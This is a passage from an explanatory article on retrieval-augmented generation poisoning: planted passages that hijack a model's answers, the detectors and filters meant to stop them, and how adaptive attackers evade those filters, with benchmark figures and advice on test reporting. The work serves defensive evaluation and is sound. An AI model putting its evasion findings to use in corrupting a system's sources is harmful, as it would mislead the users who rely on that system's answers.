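The alternative, removing one passage at a time and measuring the change, found only 24% to 34% of the poisoned passages. When one poisoned passage is removed, the others can still produce the target answer. A tester who removes clean passages one at a time could similarly conclude that none of them protected the answer when several did.

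AttnTrace is designed to start from a malicious answer, which a failed attack may not produce. A tester could trace the correct answer instead. If a clean passage ranks first, that is consistent with dilution. However, the tool ranks only what is in the context, so some passage will rank first even if the model answered from memory. Wang, Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the model itself also influences the output and leave that for future work. Their accuracy figures for attacks designed to evade the tool also cover only successful attacks. The ranking can still help a tester choose which clean passages to remove in another run. If the answer then changes from 1937 to 1947, that change is much stronger evidence of dilution than the ranking.

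A newer tool, TRACE, doesn't need an answer to start from. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, calculate how strongly each token in a passage affects the probability that the model will begin a reply with "Yes, the answer is:". TRACE looks for influential words that recur across passages, then checks them with a second calculation. It raises an alarm if they still recur, and often reveals the attacker's target answer. These are the average results for three small models on three datasets at one setting:

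| Passages in the context | Alarm raised | Target answer identified |
|---|---|---|
| Five clean | 13% | – |
| One poisoned, four clean | 10% | 0.4% |
| Three poisoned, two clean | 23% | 9% |
| Five poisoned | 88% | 81% |

With one poisoned passage, TRACE raised an alarm no more often than it did on clean contexts. Lowering the thresholds increased detection to 68%, but it can only increase false alarms, and TRACE still identified the target answer in only 8% of cases. Chen and colleagues argue that sparse poison is also less effective. It is on average, but a single poisoned passage among five still succeeded about half the time in Zou and colleagues' tests.

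Longer contexts cause the opposite problem, false alarms. At the same setting, the false-alarm rate rose from 13% with five clean passages to 58% with ten and 85% with twenty. Agreement between truthful passages can also trigger false alarms. The rate was 39% on 17 sets of clean passages in which at least three supported the correct answer.

TRACE also calculates influence within each passage separately. A high score for "1947" therefore means that the word affects the model when it processes that passage alone. The score doesn't measure whether four passages with "1937" would outweigh it, so a tester can't use it to identify dilution.

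## Judging whether a failed attack shows that a system is safe

A failed attack is evidence about one kind of poison used against one collection, model and prompt. How much it shows about the system's safety depends on whether the limit that stopped the attack would still hold if any of these changed.

Whether poisoned text is retrieved depends mainly on the attacker and the document collection. The same poison may reach the model on a topic with few good sources, or after the developer changes how documents are split. Replacing the generator does not change what is retrieved, but the new generator may be more vulnerable to any poison that gets through.

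A model's prior knowledge remains when the document collection changes, but it protects only answers about facts the model learned in training. It can't protect answers about a company's internal prices or events after training, and it may stop true updates from changing an answer. A developer who replaces the model has to measure this protection again.

Whether a model refuses depends heavily on the prompt, which is easy to edit. Refusals prevent false answers but also block useful ones, and an attacker who wants the model not to answer succeeds when it refuses. A prompt meant to protect the model can also make attacks succeed more often. Dahal and Xiong instructed Llama-3-8B to be cautious about unreliable evidence and gave it contexts with one poisoned passage. The hijack rate, as scored by their judge, rose from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 42% to 55% on NQ.

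Dilution depends on having many correct passages. Adding them to a collection weakened most attacks in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, but a developer rarely knows which questions an attacker will choose. The attacker can also plant more passages, or write one that influences the answer more than the correct ones do.

### One false passage against several clean ones

CorruptRAG, the attack from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tests whether a single passage can be enough. The attacker works in the black-box setting but knows the correct answer to each question. The model receives five passages. The table gives the range of ASRs across GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, with 100 questions per dataset and one planted text for every attack:

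| Attack | NQ | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 52–69% | 60–83% | 55–69% |
| CorruptRAG, template version | 89–97% | 84–98% | 85–94% |
| CorruptRAG, fluent version | 85–95% | 89–97% | 86–96% |

On NQ, the retriever returned the planted text for 98% of questions with CorruptRAG and 99% with PoisonedRAG, so the difference arose after retrieval. These models are old, but Korn's 81.9% with GPT-5-mini suggests that newer ones can have the same weakness.

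Clean passages outnumbered the poisoned text four to one, but correct passages may not have outnumbered it. In a check of 50 NQ questions, most had fewer than three relevant passages among the top five. A test that added correct texts to the NQ collection is therefore better evidence. The added texts cut PoisonedRAG's ASR from 69% to 14%, but cut the ASR of the two CorruptRAG versions only from 97% to 80% and from 95% to 81%.

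Zhang and colleagues found that attack success fell much more for the template version, mostly because the added texts kept the poison out of the context. This is compatible with the CorruptRAG result if more of the poison was still retrieved in that test. Correct passages can protect a system by displacing a persuasive false passage, but they protect it less reliably when the model reads both.

*InceptionRAG* reports similar resistance to dilution with two planted documents among ten. The attack success rate stayed above 48% on every dataset, even against RAGForensics, a defence that uses a language model to find and remove poisoned passages. The paper measures success by text matching, which may overstate that rate, but the result still suggests that outnumbering poisoned documents with clean ones isn't reliable protection.

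### Provenance checks and filters

Some defences limit attacks deliberately. A provenance check, for example, records where each document came from and can restrict the index to approved sources. It can keep out a stranger's page, but it doesn't establish that a document is true. An insider, or someone who has taken over an approved account, could still add a false passage. Of the 56 defence papers in the survey by Xu and colleagues, only four describe defences that act mainly on the document collection. Two of those track provenance, and the other two trace bad answers back to the passages responsible.

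Filters inspect the retrieved passages before they reach the generator. In tests with attackers who know the defence, published defences have generally stopped fewer attacks than their main reported results suggest.

Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, describe a filter with three checks:

- The clustering check converts the passages into embeddings with a second encoder, groups them, and keeps the largest group.
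- The overlap check drops passages whose opening words closely match the question.
- The memory check asks a language model to answer without passages, then drops passages that strongly contradict its answer without evidence of a genuine update. It keeps any passage it can't judge.

By default, the memory check runs only when the other two disagree. The main test used GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 retrieved passages, and five poisoned passages for each of 100 questions per dataset:

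| | NQ | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, no attack and no filter | 76% | 74% | 82% |
| Correct, attack without filter | 33% | 13% | 32% |
| Correct, attack with TRIS | 74% | 58% | 76% |
| ASR without filter | 67% | 87% | 64% |
| ASR with TRIS | 3% | 14% | 4% |

The paper calls the accuracy with TRIS "clean accuracy", but it comes from poisoned runs. The gaps of 2, 16 and 6 points from the first row therefore combine the effects of poison that gets past the filter and clean passages that the filter discards. They don't show how many answers the filter would spoil in a collection without poison. Bin Munir and colleagues attribute the large gap on HotpotQA to the memory check, which can remove passages that must be combined to answer a question.

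TRIS has no formal guarantee, and its best results depend on how the test poison was written. On NQ, the overlap check alone cut the ASR from 67% to 4%. Against an attacker who knew the design but not its settings, the ASR was 45% without a defence, 32% with the clustering and overlap checks, and 15% when the memory check ran on every question. That last setting added 16 to 19 seconds per question. The memory check is also limited by what the model already knows. It abstained on all ten questions about events after the model's training, so it removed no true passages and could not have removed false ones.

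The number of retrieved passages matters too. With five passages retrieved (k = 5), TRIS had an attack success rate of 85% to 93%. Bin Munir and colleagues attribute this to unreliable clustering when there are so few passages. Another possible cause is that five planted passages can fill the whole context. If the filter rejects everything, the software uses the unfiltered passages.

A filter can also fail when the attacker poisons more passages. Dahal and Xiong tested a detector based on retrieval scores that caught 59 of 60 answers containing the attacker's target when one passage was poisoned, but none when five were. A tester therefore needs to try both fewer and more poisoned passages.

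Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, examined how the choice of test poison affects published filters. At least eight of 21 evaluations used poison that contained the target question word for word. When Kumar and Sahaym removed the question from PoisonedRAG's passages, the retriever still returned 93% of them, but the share that a filter called RAGuard missed rose from 19% to 76%. The preprint covers only four collections, but the comparison changes only one feature of the poison, so the cause of the increase is fairly clear.

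The test also has to cover the filter's threshold. Edemacu and colleagues note that a loose threshold lets poison through while a strict one removes clean texts. AUROC measures how well a detector ranks poisoned documents above clean ones across all thresholds, so a detector can score well even when its threshold is badly chosen. In one test by Kumar and Sahaym, their own detector had an AUROC of 0.953 but missed 98.6% of the poison at the threshold it used. With a new threshold that rejected 5% of clean documents, it missed 32.1%. Twelve of the 21 evaluations didn't report how many clean documents the filter rejected at its working threshold.

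More layers of defense don't necessarily solve these problems. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) combines document screening, trust-based reranking and a consensus check across three language models. In its tests, the same poisoned context could mislead both the reranking and the consensus check.

### Answering from each passage separately

A different defence lets some poison reach the model but limits its influence. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, in which the model answers the question once for each passage, seeing only that passage. A poisoned passage can therefore directly spoil only one of the separate answers. Software then combines the answers. For multiple-choice questions, it counts votes. For short written answers, one version collects keywords that appear in enough separate answers, and the model writes a final answer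 from those keywords without seeing the passages.

This makes a guarantee possible. Suppose the bridge system retrieves k = 10 passages, and an attacker can get at most m poisoned ones into the context. The poison pushes out the m lowest-ranked clean passages, leaving 10 − m. Each passage gives one vote, or none if it doesn't contain an answer. Let a be the number of clean votes for the leading answer and b the number for the runner-up. The leading answer is certain to win if:

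a − b > m

The attacker can add at most m votes to any answer, so they can't close a larger gap. Here is an invented set of votes:

| Poisoned passages (m) | Clean passages left | Votes for 1937 | Votes for 1933 | Lead | 1937 guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 1 | 5 | Yes |
| 2 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 4 | Yes |
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 3 | No |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 | No |

An attacker with three poisoned passages could raise 1933 to four votes and force a tie. Using them for 1947 would produce only three votes, which would lose, but the guarantee has to cover every possible wrong answer.

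In the best case, every clean passage votes for 1937. The condition is then 10 − m > m, so the system can tolerate at most four poisoned passages. On a poorly covered topic, perhaps only one clean passage contains an answer. A one-vote lead can't guarantee the result against even one poisoned passage. The guarantee also assumes that the leading clean answer is correct and that the attacker poisons no more than m passages. RobustRAG doesn't enforce that limit, so an earlier part of the system has to.

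Xiang and colleagues tested 100 questions per dataset, each with ten passages from Google Search, one of them malicious. The results are for Llama-2-7B with the keyword version. RealtimeQA contains questions about current events.

| | RealtimeQA, ordinary RAG | RealtimeQA, RobustRAG | NQ, ordinary RAG | NQ, RobustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without attack | 61% | 64% | 57% | 56% |
| Correct under PoisonedRAG | 9% | 64% | 33% | 55% |
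| ASR under PoisonedRAG | 76% | 11% | 38% | 9% |
| Guaranteed correct | 0% | 34% | 0% | 31% |

RobustRAG answered 64% of RealtimeQA questions correctly under the PoisonedRAG attack. Prior knowledge can't explain this result, because the model answered only 2% correctly without retrieved passages. The 64% measures accuracy against one attack, whereas RobustRAG's guaranteed accuracy of 34% holds for any single malicious passage. Its accuracy against the worst possible passage therefore lies between 34% and 64%.

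The defence had little effect on clean accuracy here, though another version lost 7 points on RealtimeQA with Mistral-7B. Responses took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long. Questions that need facts from several passages are harder for the defence, because each separate answer draws on only one passage. The guarantee no longer holds once five of the ten passages are poisoned. Attacks beyond the limit can succeed. With five planted passages and k = 5, Dahal and Xiong's adaptation of RobustRAG gave the target answer on 71% of HotpotQA questions and 57% of NQ questions, counting only questions where the judge reached a clear verdict.

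A later method, *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), changes how the passages are combined. It forms small subsets of the retrieved passages and converts each subset into an embedding. It then finds the smallest region that contains more than half of these embeddings and gives the model a weighted average of the passages in the region's central subset. On MS-MARCO with 20% of the retrieved passages poisoned, the attack success rate was 1% and accuracy was 71%.

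Tan and colleagues' guarantee limits how far the poison can shift the combined embedding, but it doesn't ensure a correct answer. It holds only if more than half of the subsets are free of poison. With ten passages and subsets of two, there are 45 subsets. Two poisoned passages leave 28 of them clean, but three leave only 21, so the guarantee covers at most two poisoned passages. Tan and colleagues say that clean and poisoned passages don't need to be clearly separated in the embedding space, but their argument that the centre stays among the clean subsets depends on that separation.

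*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) looks for a large set of documents that don't contradict each other, taking their search rank into account. In its adaptive test, the modified attack passed the contradiction check more often but did less harm. When Kumar and Sahaym tested this kind of check, it rejected 42% of clean documents, although losing a clean document doesn't always change the answer. *RAGSentinel* (2026) also offers a certificate.

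### What a test report should state

A low ASR is worth reporting because it shows that someone who reuses the tested attack with the same budget would probably gain little. Developers can also compare the ASR of two versions of a system on the same poison to see whether an update made it more vulnerable. For many systems, an attacker who copies a published method is a realistic threat, and making that attacker work harder has some value.

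A low ASR may not show that a system is safe, because a real attacker can change choices that the test holds fixed. Even for the tested attack, no hijacks in 100 independent questions is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3.6%. The average also doesn't show which questions are vulnerable. An attacker who can try the system first will choose those questions, and may need only one hijacked answer.

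A test report should therefore state the exposure rate, all four outcomes, the regime, the attacker's budget, and how many clean questions the defence causes the system to refuse or answer wrongly. The budget includes how many passages the attacker planted, what the attacker could see, and whether the attacker knew about the defence. Xu and colleagues also ask for the system's configuration, the delay a defence adds, and the statistical uncertainty.

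If the system has a defence, Dahal and Xiong recommend four matched runs of the same questions, with and without poison and with and without the defence. The tester should count the hijacks the defence introduces as well as those it prevents. Dahal and Xiong read 40 answers whose string-matching result had changed under TrustRAG and found that the defence had prevented 16 hijacks but introduced 6.

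Suppose a developer adds a filter to the bridge assistant and tests it on 100 questions, with one planted passage for each and an attacker who doesn't know about the filter. These results are invented:

| Run | Exposed | Correct | Hijack | Abstention | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, no filter | – | 82 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Clean, filter | – | 75 | 0 | 17 | 8 |
| Poisoned, no filter | 92 | 26 | 60 | 6 | 8 |
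| Poisoned, filter | 12 | 68 | 9 | 15 | 8 |

With the filter, the ASR is 9%. The attack is retrieval-limited, because the filter reduces the number of questions exposed to poison from 92 to 12, but the attack still hijacks 9 of those 12. The filter also reduces the number of correct answers on clean questions by seven and adds seven refusals. These figures support using the filter against this kind of poison, but an attacker who got past it could expect an ASR of about 60%.
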